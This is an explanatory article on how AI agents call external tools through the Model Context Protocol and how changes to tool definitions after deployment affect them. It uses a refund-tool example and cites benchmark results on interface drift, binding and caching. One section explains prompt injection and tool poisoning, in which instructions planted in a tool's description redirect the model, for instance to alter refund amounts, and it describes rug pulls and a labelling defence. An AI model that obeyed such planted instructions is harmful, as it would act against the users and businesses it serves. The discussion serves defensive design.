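# How AI agents can safely use tools whose interfaces change after deployment

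## How an agent calls an external tool

An AI agent uses a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software runs at the model's request, such as looking up an order, sending an email or refunding a customer. The model learns how to call a tool from a short description and a formal list of inputs. Often a different company runs the tool and can rewrite the description, change the inputs or replace the tool while agents are using it. An agent that sent correct calls last week may then send wrong ones, sometimes without any error message. Following an ordinary call from start to finish shows where checks against this can go.

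Models need tools because on their own they only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, a model suggests a list of steps and guesses at the state of systems it can't inspect, while the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand.

### The parties to a call

The user is the person the agent works for, such as a support worker at an online shop. The model reads the user's request and decides which tool to call. The client is the software that fetches tool definitions, shows them to the model and sends the model's calls to the server. The server is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. The agent sees only a tool's definition, and the code behind the tool stays on the server.

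Clients and servers need a common message format, and many now use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It specifies how a client requests a list of tools, sends a call and receives the result. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted the protocol.

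The current specification is dated 28 July 2026. In the post announcing it, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and the monitoring company Honeycomb said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January. Use of the protocol is clearly growing fast, but neither the download count nor the foundation's ratio measures how many people depend on it, because downloads include automated installations and the foundation doesn't give the number of calls behind its ratio.

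Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) splits the client into a host application, which keeps the conversation and enforces permissions, and a set of connectors, each of which communicates with exactly one server. (The document uses "client" only for the connectors, but here the word covers both.) One design principle that matters for safety is that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation. The server behind a refund tool therefore receives a customer number and an amount, but not the message in which the support worker asked for 50 euros. Only the client and the user can check whether the amount matches the message.

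### What a tool definition contains

The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. The name identifies the tool on its server, but two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. A plain-language description explains what the tool does. OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers give a model tool definitions directly, without MCP, and these definitions also include a name, description and schema.

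Other parts are optional. A title and icons are for display to people, and an output schema describes the structure of the result. Annotations are hints about how the tool behaves. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four yes-or-no hints now in use: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool reaches outside its local system. If a server gives no annotations, the client should cautiously assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its local system. Because the server writes its own annotations, the specification requires a client to treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

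Both kinds of schema use JSON Schema. JSON is a text format for data, which puts pairs of names and values inside braces, as in `{"location": "Paris"}`. JSON Schema is a vocabulary, itself written in JSON, for stating which pieces of JSON count as valid. A reader needs only a few of its keywords:

- `type` gives the kind of value: `string` for text, `integer` for a whole number, `number` for any number, `boolean` for true or false, `array` for a list, `object` for a set of named fields.
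- `properties` lists the fields of an object, each with a small schema of its own.
- `required` lists the fields that a call must include. Any other field is optional.
- `enum` lists the only values a field may take.
- `additionalProperties`, when set to `false`, rules out any field that the schema does not list.

The weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* has a schema with a required string, `location`, and an optional `unit`, whose `enum` contains only `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. A program can check calls against this schema and would reject `"unit": "kelvin"`. Fields can also have a `description`, but the program ignores it when checking a call, so only the model or a person can interpret it.

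### The refund tool

Suppose that a payment company runs an MCP server for online shops, and that one of its tools pays money back to customers. In programmers' shorthand the tool is `create_refund(user_id, amount)`. This is its full definition:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer. The amount is in cents.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
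      "user_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the customer to refund"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in cents"
      }
    },
    "required": ["user_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A valid call has exactly two fields, a piece of text and a whole number. The definition has no annotations, so the cautious defaults apply. They suit this tool because a client that sends the same refund request twice may well pay twice. The definition also has no output schema, and the result comes back as plain text.

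The support worker now asks the agent to refund 50 euros to customer `u_1042` for a damaged lamp. Fifty euros is 5000 cents, so the correct call is:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "user_id": "u_1042",
      "amount": 5000
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplies the name and the arguments, and the client adds the rest. The first line names JSON-RPC, a standard format in which one program asks another to run a function, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. (A real request also carries the protocol version and some facts about the client, which the specification leaves out of its own examples for brevity.)

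An `amount` of 50 is also a whole number, so it would pass the same check, but the customer would receive half a euro. The words "in cents" are the only part of the definition that distinguishes the right call from the wrong one.

### One call, step by step

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the definitions of the tools available to that client. How often the client repeats this request varies.
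2. The client passes the support worker's message to the model together with the definitions. Both go into the model's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it writes.
3. The model picks `create_refund` and writes the call as JSON. No money has moved yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses, the model runs nothing itself; it produces a structured request, and other code acts on it.
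4. The client reads the request, can check it against the schema, and may ask the user to confirm it.
5. The client sends the `tools/call` message. The server has to validate the inputs and check the caller's access rights, and then it makes the refund.
6. The server returns a result, for instance the text "Refunded 5000 cents to customer u_1042". The client puts this into the context and runs the model again. The model either writes another call, which takes the process back to step 4, or tells the support worker that the refund is done.

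Step 4 is the last point at which anyone on the user's side can stop the refund. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a human should always be able to deny a call, and the client should show the user the inputs before sending them. In specifications of this kind, "should" means a strong recommendation rather than an obligation, so a client can skip the confirmation and still comply. Even when clients do ask for confirmation, users may not check what they are approving. Beretta, Carlock and Pease observe in *MCP Tools*, a security article from the software company Elastic, that people now give blanket consent to tool calls without looking at definitions, inputs or outputs. They give no count, but the claim is plausible to anyone who has clicked through a long run of confirmation boxes.

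For some tools, the developer's software does not perform step 4. Anthropic runs its web search and a few other tools on its own machines, and those calls have usually finished before the developer's application receives anything.

A server can report a failed call as either a protocol error or a tool execution error. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error is returned as a result flagged `isError` and covers cases such as an out-of-range value or a broken business rule. The specification recommends that clients show execution errors to the model, since it can often correct its arguments and try again. The server can report only the errors it detects, and it would not detect a mistaken refund of 50 cents to a real customer.

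### How a model differs from an ordinary program

Anthropic tells engineers that they can treat tool use like any other typed interface, in which they define the schema, handle the call, and return a result. The comparison works well for the form of a call but less well for its meaning. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode in which the model's calls reliably fit the schema, and Anthropic has an equivalent.

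A programmer who writes ordinary software that calls `create_refund` reads the documentation once, sees that amounts are in cents, and writes a line of code that multiplies euros by 100. A compiler or a test can catch a misspelt field before the software is used, and the line does the same thing on every run. The model instead works out the conversion again for each call from the text in its context, and no compiler checks the call in advance.

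If the payment company adds a field and describes it clearly, the agent can start using the field without anyone rewriting code. But a model can also carry on where ordinary software would stop. A program with no customer number to send will usually halt with an error, whereas Anthropic warns developers that its Haiku models may infer missing parameters.

Training can give a model some built-in knowledge of a tool's interface. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, such as those for running commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. The company says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The model has no such training on a payment company's `create_refund` tool, so it depends on the tool's definition.

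The model therefore relies on the wording of the definition for some of what code would handle elsewhere. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text that the model gets. It also advises developers to move work from the model into code where they can. In its example, a function that submits a refund has no field for the order number, because the application already has the number and can add it in code. A shop could do the same with `user_id` whenever the support worker has the customer's record open, so that the model supplies only the amount.

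### Prompt injection

Tool descriptions also influence the model because they are placed in the system prompt, the text in which a developer gives the model its standing instructions. Anthropic combines the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions into one system prompt, and OpenAI likewise inserts function definitions into the system message. The payment company's sentences therefore appear next to the shop's, and the model can rely on little besides wording and position to work out whose instructions count.

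This makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them although neither the user nor the developer gave them. The text may be a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. When the instructions are in a tool's description, its parameters or other parts of its definition, security researchers call this tool poisoning. Beretta and colleagues point out that a poisoned tool can do harm without the model ever calling it. Its description is in the context as soon as the client loads it, and can change how the model uses a different tool. For example, text attached to a harmless-looking utility could alter the amounts the model passes to `create_refund`. Clients often hide definitions from users by default, so the person who accepts a tool may see little more than its name while the model receives the full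 text.

No known wording of the system prompt reliably prevents this, and some practitioners instead try to limit what an injected instruction could trigger. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, meaning one that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. `create_refund` is blue, and a tool that reads incoming customer emails is red. But a label can become wrong if the tool's definition changes. The payment company writes the description of `create_refund`, and if the company or an intruder on its server adds new instructions there a month later, the blue tool becomes red as well.

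## What can change in a tool, how often it does, and what it costs agents

The payment company behind `create_refund` can add instructions to the tool's description, add or rename a field, switch from cents to euros, or rewrite the code on its server without changing the definition. An interface change is any change to a tool's definition or to the catalogue, the set of tool definitions the model can choose from at a given moment. A behaviour change is a change in what a tool does while its definition stays the same. A client can detect an interface change, but not a behaviour change, by comparing the new definitions with the old ones.

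Some behaviour changes are intended as improvements. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two releases of an MCP server for Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Both releases gave the model the same definition of the tool being called. The older release mistook part of one call for a command option and created a file, while the newer, patched release rejected the call.

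Programmers also sort changes by what happens to existing callers. A change is compatible if the server still accepts every call that was correct before, and each of those calls still has the same effect. Any other change is breaking. The usual advice is to raise the server's major version number when a schema change is breaking, and to keep the old schema working while clients switch over. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) repeats this advice for MCP. The advice suits callers that send the same calls every time.

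### Six changes to the refund tool

Six changes to `create_refund` will serve as test cases from here on. Each starts from the original definition.

- A: The company adds an optional text field, `note`, for a remark about the refund.
- B: The company renames `user_id` to `customer_id`. The field still takes the same customer number and is still required.
- C: The server now reads `amount` as euros. The company replaces "in cents" with "in euros" in the descriptions and leaves the field's name and type as they were.
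- D: A second tool appears in the catalogue, and its description overlaps with that of `create_refund`. It might be `issue_credit`, "Compensate a customer for a problem with an order", which grants shop credit and returns no money.
- E: Someone adds an instruction to the description of `create_refund` that serves an attacker.
- F: The server secretly starts copying customer numbers and amounts to a third party, and the definition stays the same.

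Last week's correct call refunded 50 euros to customer `u_1042` by sending a `user_id` and an `amount` of 5000. The same call now has these results:

| Change | What differs in the definitions | What the server does with last week's call |
|---|---|---|
| A | One more optional field | Refunds 50 euros |
| B | The name of a field | Rejects the call |
| C | The wording of the descriptions | Refunds 5,000 euros |
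| D | One more tool | Refunds 50 euros |
| E | The wording of one description | Refunds 50 euros |
| F | Nothing | Refunds 50 euros and copies the data |

Change B is breaking, and the agent finds out at once because the old call lacks the required `customer_id` and includes `user_id`, which the schema doesn't allow. Change C is also breaking, but the old call still has the right form, so the server accepts it, pays out a hundred times too much and returns no error. Change F counts as breaking because the call now has an effect it didn't have before, although nobody at the shop can see that effect. The other three changes are compatible, including E, so a change that makes the agent act against its user can pass the programmer's test.

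GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories, has had a change much like C. Kim and Kang found that when a call to create a repository omits the optional `private` field, version 1.3.0 requests a public repository and version 1.4.0 requests a private one. Suppose an agent reads the 1.4.0 definition, correctly omits the field, and waits for the user's approval. If the operator goes back to 1.3.0 in the meantime, the approved call creates a public repository. Setting `private` to true in the call avoided the problem in both versions.

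Experiments on changing tools cover these cases unevenly. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests outdated examples in descriptions, renamed fields and added look-alike tools. It assumes that the tool works as before, which excludes C and F. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a model plays the maintainer of an MCP server and removes, misnames or duplicates tools. Some of its edits switch a documented convention for numbering items, which comes closer to C. An agent that handles renamed fields and look-alike tools well could still pay out 5,000 euros.

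### Why adding is not always safe

A common rule for changing interfaces is that "it is always safe to add, never safe to remove". *Schema Entropy*, a tianpan.co blog post that states the rule this way, counts new tools and new optional fields with documented defaults as safe. The rule generally holds for ordinary programs. A refund script at the shop would send the same two fields as before and keep working through changes A, D and E.

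*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* represents a model's call as y = M(x, I), where M is the model, x is the user's request with its context, and I is the interface the model sees. For the shop's script, y depends only on x. A compatible change guarantees that the old call would still work, but the model may no longer produce it once I has changed.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with changing MCP servers. In one example, the search tool on a server for Chinese train tickets gained two optional fields, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`. Searches that left out both fields would still work as before. An agent running on GPT-5.4 had found trains from Hangzhou to Beijing before the change. Afterwards, it set both fields to 0, got no results, and repeated the mistaken calls.

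The `note` field in change A creates the same kind of choice, because the model has to decide whether to fill it in and with what. It might copy in the customer's whole complaint, which the payment company doesn't need to see. After change D, the model may make a valid call that grants shop credit to a customer who wanted money back. A post on tianpan.co describes an agent that confuses an existing search tool with a newly added, more specific one, which counts against the post's own claim that new tools are safe.

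### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues collected 9,273 historical versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of about 18 per server. They compared each server's initial tools with those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so fewer than half remained unchanged.

The researchers also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attributed this mainly to failed deployments, as servers evolved and their parts became incompatible. But an abandoned project can return the same errors, so the decline is better evidence that tools stop working than that their interfaces change.

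The same six kinds of change were the most frequent in both collections:

- a rewritten tool description
- a new tool
- a rewritten parameter description
- a new optional parameter
- a replaced tool
- a rewritten tool description together with a new optional parameter

Only replacing a tool would normally count as breaking. Most changes developers make to their tools are therefore either additions, which the rule about adding treats as safe, or rewordings that would not affect an ordinary program. Servers also tended to gain tools, parameters and longer descriptions as they aged, which gives the model more to read and choose from.

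Two studies of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, cover more servers in less detail. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the text or destination changed but every identifier stayed the same. Silent changes include any rewritten description, so a corrected typo counts the same as a switch from cents to euros. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither figure measures changes to the tools themselves.

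Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found much more stability. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the servers that changed in Kraishan's study make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data, although the two counted somewhat different things. How often an agent meets a changed tool probably depends mostly on which servers it uses.

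Look-alike tools from competing companies, one form of change D, seem to be rare. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and found that 2.8% of tools had a near-duplicate description, in every case on the same server. The payment company is therefore more likely than a competitor to cause the confusion, by adding a variant of its own tool. However, comparing descriptions would miss two tools that do the same job but are worded differently. A random draw also wouldn't show the overlap a shop creates when it installs two payment services.

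Kraishan scanned source code from 14,353 servers for hostile instructions like those in change E and found none in their tool descriptions. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It also examined the code at only one moment, so it would have missed any rug pull (a harmful change made after approval) that happened after the scan.

### What MCPEvol-Bench measured

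To find out how tool changes affect agents, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 MCP servers, with 1,272 tools in total, as a developer might. In each round, the model chose one of 11 kinds of change and edited the server's code, with instructions to keep old calls working. Four kinds affect whole tools, four affect parameters, and three only reword descriptions. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check that the altered tools worked.

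Agents built on 12 models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of change. On average, a task gave the agent about 26 tools and required about four calls. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add an entry to a travel plan. DeepSeek-Chat scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on how fully the agent did what the user had asked. The last column below shows the change from the first score to the last.

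| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
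| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The top three models scored almost the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell far less than the other two when the tools changed. A developer choosing between them using a test with fixed tools would not see this difference. The two weakest models' scores hardly changed, probably because those models were already failing most tasks. A separate planning score fell further for some models, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 5.71 to 3.87.

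For the three strongest models, the researchers also estimated how each kind of change affected scores. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, adding a tool and rewording the descriptions of related tools lowered them by 0.90, and rewording a tool's description alone lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13, while pruning parameters raised them by 0.08 and replacing a tool raised them by 0.10. These results nearly reverse the rule that adding is safe and removing is not. But in this benchmark, another tool took over the main functions of a removed tool, and a replacement had to cover the old tool's main uses, so the agent rarely lost the ability to do something. The estimates are also rough, because when a server had undergone several kinds of change, the researchers split the loss evenly among them.

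The errors that increased were mostly errors of judgement. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or stopping too early, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's output, each rose by roughly 35%. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly. In one case, a tool that fetches web pages got a new description mentioning a "configurable request body". Claude Sonnet 4.6 then added two invalid search options to a web address, and the page failed to load. The user had asked for a public web page listing the latest five papers in a field, but the agent published one with outdated papers from 2023. Checking the call against the tool's schema wouldn't have caught the invalid options, because a web address containing them is still text.

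In all these runs, the agent received the current definitions at the start, so the losses come from reading and using the changed tools. An agent with a stale definition, meaning one it still uses after the server has changed it, has an additional problem.

### How far to trust the numbers

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 historical versions of real servers and 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the historical versions than on the current ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.7% lower, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. These losses are close to the simulated ones, but in the simulation agents did worse on later versions, not earlier ones.

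In both cases, the agents did best on the version for which the researchers had written the tasks. The researchers generated the tasks from the original servers and checked them in trial runs, which favors those servers. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from a poorer fit between task and tool rather than from the change itself. The result still matters to a shop, since its staff will also have built their requests and routines around the original tools, but 13.7% is a poor estimate of the loss from a typical update.

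Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. When three human experts ranked attempts from the three stages, DeepSeek-Chat's rankings agreed fairly well with theirs, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). This agreement supports the direction of the results more than their size. Also, a drop of 13.7% on a 10-point scale doesn't mean the agent failed 13.7% more tasks.

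A model wrote the changes, so they may differ from those developers would make. The simulated changes resembled real updates about as much as real updates resembled one another, by three measures of similarity between code edits. But changes with similar code can differ in how much they confuse an agent. The model was also told to make the largest changes that fitted each server's purpose, so five in a row are probably harder on an agent than an ordinary month of updates.

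Other choices make the test easier than real use. Each task came with a fixed set of suitable servers, so the agent never had to search a large catalogue, where additions like change D could do more harm. The researchers also left out servers that need an access key, which in practice rules out most payment services. They say companies maintain many of those servers and update them more often.

They also tried to recover some of the loss by adding components to the GPT-5.4 agent, one at a time, and testing it on the servers after five rounds. Reflection, in which the model reviews its mistakes before trying again, raised task fulfilment from 6.24 to 6.60, and planning ahead raised it to 6.52. A memory of workflows from earlier tasks raised it to 6.71, recovering almost half of the 0.99 points that GPT-5.4 had lost. The researchers report these gains only for the changed servers, so the components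 may improve the agent's performance in general, not just on changed tools.

### When a tool disappears

Agents seem to do better with additions than with removals in a benchmark from Amazon and UC Berkeley. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop and changed it in three steps. They first added capabilities, such as paying in instalments, then added shortcut tools that do in one call what used to take several, and finally removed some tools. They repeated this 50 times with different changes. Agents had to help a simulated customer, and their success rate is the share of the customer's successive requests they satisfied.

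GPT-5 started at 56%, rose to 65% with the new capabilities and 77% with the shortcuts, then fell to 45% after the removals. Claude Opus 4.5 started at 49% and scored 46%, 62% and 37% at the same stages. Qwen3-235B did worse after the additions, falling from 59% to 46% by the time it had the shortcuts. Of the five models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ended above its starting point.

The two benchmarks probably give different results for added tools because their tasks were chosen differently. Li and colleagues wrote new tasks for every version of the Amazon shop, so a new tool often came with tasks that called for it. In MCPEvol-Bench the tasks stayed the same, so a new tool was mostly a distraction. A support worker who handles the same refunds every day is closer to the situation in MCPEvol-Bench. The new tasks also make it harder to compare scores between versions of the shop, because a change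 in score may partly reflect the change in tasks, even though the researchers balanced their difficulty.

Removals hurt more in this benchmark because they could take away a capability or a path to information. GPT-5 made 8.1 tool calls per task on the original shop and 20.6 after the removals, but completed less. Li and colleagues attribute the extra calls to the agent repeatedly retrying tools that were gone. Across all versions, the most common failure was using wrong or obsolete tools.

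Memory also did less well here. The researchers gave agents either a full record of earlier interactions or a written summary. After the removals, the full record lowered the success rate of four of the five models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 falling from 46% to 37%. With the summary, DeepSeek-V3.2 instead rose to 52%, but Qwen3-235B fell from 36% to 19%. The researchers conclude that experience with earlier versions becomes stale or misleading once tools change, which may explain why memory helped in MCPEvol-Bench but did less well here. After change B, an agent that remembers dozens of successful refunds with `user_id` has more reason to repeat the mistake than an agent without that memory.

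### Habits learned in training

A model can also retain an old interface from its training. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to do simulated household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table, by calling 13 tools. They then tested the models on altered versions of the tools, with matching definitions in the prompt. The milder alteration renamed tools and fields, for example changing `Go` to `NavigateTo`. The stronger one also merged the 13 tools into five, each with an `action` field that selects the operation.

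They varied how much help the models had in training and testing. With the least help, each tool had only a one-line description. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on the old interface handled the new names but completed only 2.7% of the tasks with the merged tools. Without that training, the same model completed 13.5%.

A second training method produced a much stronger model with the same weakness. With one-line descriptions and merged tools, 81.2% of its calls were malformed. Many used plausible names such as `GoToLocation`, which existed in neither version. When the model had trained with full descriptions and extra information at each step, 95.7% of its calls had a valid form, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. But 34.9% of those well-formed calls were impossible in the current situation, so even this model had adapted better to the new call format than to choosing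 among merged operations.

The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the fuller descriptions, because the extra information also included a list of the tools usable at each moment. That list came from the simulator's internal data about the household, and an outside company's server wouldn't usually supply one. The study also used only small models, mainly in one environment, although a test on a simulated shopping site showed a similar drop, from 54.7% to 33.5%. Larger models may separate old habits from new instructions more easily.

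The results for change B are mildly reassuring, since new names alone did little damage when the model could read them. They are less reassuring for companies that train a model on a particular interface, as Anthropic does for a few common tools. The extra reliability Anthropic reports may depend on those tools' schemas staying fixed. If the shop trained a small model on the payment company's tools, and the payment company then merged refunds, credits and cancellations into one tool, that model could do worse than one without the training, even if it could read the new definition.

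## When the agent learns what a tool looks like

When a model reads a tool's definition from its context instead of relying on its training, the client determines how recent that definition is. Binding means fixing which tool definition a call will rely on. Developers can do this when they build the agent or leave it to the client while the agent is running, which is known as late binding. Late binding picks up changes sooner but gives people less time to inspect them.

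### Late binding before AI agents

Programmers had this choice long before AI agents existed. In C, the compiler and linker usually determine, before the program starts, which function a call will run. Python looks the function up by name each time the program reaches the call. A programmer can therefore replace a function while the program is running, but a misspelt name causes an error only when the line containing it runs.

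Networked computers also look up information as they run. A web browser gets a site's current address from the Domain Name System (DNS) and can reuse it for a period that the site's operator sets.

In these older cases, a programmer has already decided what the arguments mean, but an agent that binds late works that out at run time too.

### Five moments for binding

A shop could bind `create_refund` at any of five moments.

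- **In the agent's code.** A developer copies the definition into the program and tests the agent with it. The payment company can't add an instruction to that copy later, so change E never reaches the model. But the copy stays the same until the developer releases a new version.
- **At deployment.** The shop's release process fetches the current definition and stores it with the new version of the agent. Automatic tests can use the stored copy before any customer is affected. A shop that releases every two weeks may use a definition that is two weeks old.
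- **At the start of a session.** The client fetches the definition when the support worker opens a conversation and keeps it until the conversation ends. The shop doesn't have to release anything to get the new definition, but nobody there sees the new text before the model does. A conversation that stays open all day relies on the morning's definition.
- **At each request.** The client fetches the definition whenever the support worker sends a message. The definition is then rarely more than a few minutes old, at the cost of more traffic. Calls made under an old definition remain in the conversation, where the model may copy them.
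- **Just before each call.** The client fetches the definition again after the model has written the call and the support worker has confirmed it. If the definition has changed, the client discards the call and has the model write a new one. This costs an extra request for every call.

The next table shows what happens after changes B and C if the client never fetches a definition earlier than planned.

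| Moment of binding | Change B: `user_id` becomes `customer_id` | Change C: cents become euros |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's code | Refunds fail until the developer updates the agent | Refunds are 100 times too large until someone notices |
| At deployment | Refunds fail until the next deployment | Refunds are too large until the next deployment |
| At the start of a session | Refunds fail in conversations that are already open | Refunds are too large in conversations that are already open |
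| At each request | A refund fails if the change comes while the agent is handling the request | A refund is too large if the change comes while the agent is handling the request |
| Just before each call | The client sees the new name and the model rewrites the call | The client sees the new wording and the model rewrites the call |

A model with the new definition can still get the call wrong. After change C, for example, it could miss the word "euros". Later binding also lets a hostile instruction like the one in change E reach the shop's model sooner. A client can use current definitions and still have them reviewed if it fetches late, uses fingerprints to compare each definition with an approved one, and stops whenever they differ.

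### How an MCP client fetches definitions

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client fetches tool definitions with a `tools/list` request, which can't ask for a single tool such as `create_refund`. The MCP specification recommends that servers return tools in the same order whenever the list hasn't changed. This avoids confusion. It also saves money, because a model provider can often reuse its earlier processing of a prompt if the beginning of the prompt is identical.

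Long tool lists arrive in pages, which a client can store separately. If the payment company changes its tools while a client is fetching the pages, the client may get one tool twice and miss another. A client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page.

Servers can also announce changes. A server that has declared the `listChanged` capability should send `notifications/tools/list_changed` when its list of available tools changes. The notification doesn't identify the changed tool or contain the new definition, so the client has to send another `tools/list` request and compare the new list with the old one. A developer might take "list of available tools" to cover only added and removed tools, and build a server that sends nothing after change C, which alters a few words inside one definition.

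Some clients have ignored the notification. *MCP*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a test of Cursor's command-line client with a server that starts with one tool. Calling that tool makes the server add a second one and send the notification, but the second tool didn't appear until the user restarted the session. The blog post *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* describes the same fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to a February 2026 update to the post, version 2.1.0 fixed the fault, and OpenAI closed a proposed fix for its own agent, Codex, because the company accepts outside code only by invitation. The Cursor post reports the fault in Claude Code too. This conflicts with the February update unless the fault came back or the two posts describe different versions.

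These are individual reports about software that changes often, so a shop would have to test the client it uses. The two users noticed the problem because a tool they expected was missing. After change C, however, the expected tool is there and seems to work, so a support worker would have no reason to suspect that the client had ignored a notification.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Large services divide requests among several copies of a server, called instances. Under the previous version of MCP, a client calling a remote server began with an `initialize` exchange and received a session identifier. As Model Context Protocol explains in its preview of the 28 July 2026 revision, this identifier tied the client to the instance that issued it. The revision removed both the exchange and the sessions. Each request now carries all the information needed to process it, so any instance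 can handle it. The request also states a protocol version, but this is the version of MCP, not of `create_refund`.

Tool lists no longer vary by connection. A server may still adjust the list to a user's access rights, for instance by leaving `create_refund` out of a trainee's list. But two support workers with the same rights should get the same list, whatever either has done before. The new rule seems to exclude the design both complaining users wanted, in which calling a setup tool makes other tools appear.

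The revision also gave every list a lifetime in milliseconds, `ttlMs`. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed it partly because many clients and servers have trouble maintaining the long-lived connections that notifications need. Clients also had no way to tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. Her proposal cites DNS and web caching, which have long used such lifetimes.

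Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines a list as fresh while

`now < t_received + ttlMs`

where `t_received` is the time at which the client received it. Once this no longer holds, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. The lifetime is a hint, and the server may change its tools before it ends. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because a client may go on using an expired list if its attempt to fetch a new one fails.

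### How a client learns of a change early

To be notified of changes before the stored list's lifetime ends, a client has to open a separate message stream by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to `true`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026). The server replies with the kinds of notification it will send, and the client should check this reply because the server may not support notifications of tool-list changes. When a `list_changed` notification arrives, the stored list becomes stale immediately, even if its lifetime has not ended. McCaffrey's proposal adds that the client should then fetch the list again. A commenter on the Cursor post could not find such an explicit rule in the earlier specification.

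A client can still miss a notification. According to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes, the revision removed the feature that resent messages after a broken stream. If the stream breaks at 12:04, the payment company changes the tool at 12:05, and the client reconnects at 12:06, the client never receives the notification. It can still learn of the change by fetching the tool list whenever it reconnects.

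Clients built for the previous version may also learn of a change too late. According to *Subscriptions*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for PHP developers, the new stream doesn't reach these clients. Over the web, such a client receives a queued notification with the response to its next request. If that request is a refund based on the old definition, the notification arrives with the result.

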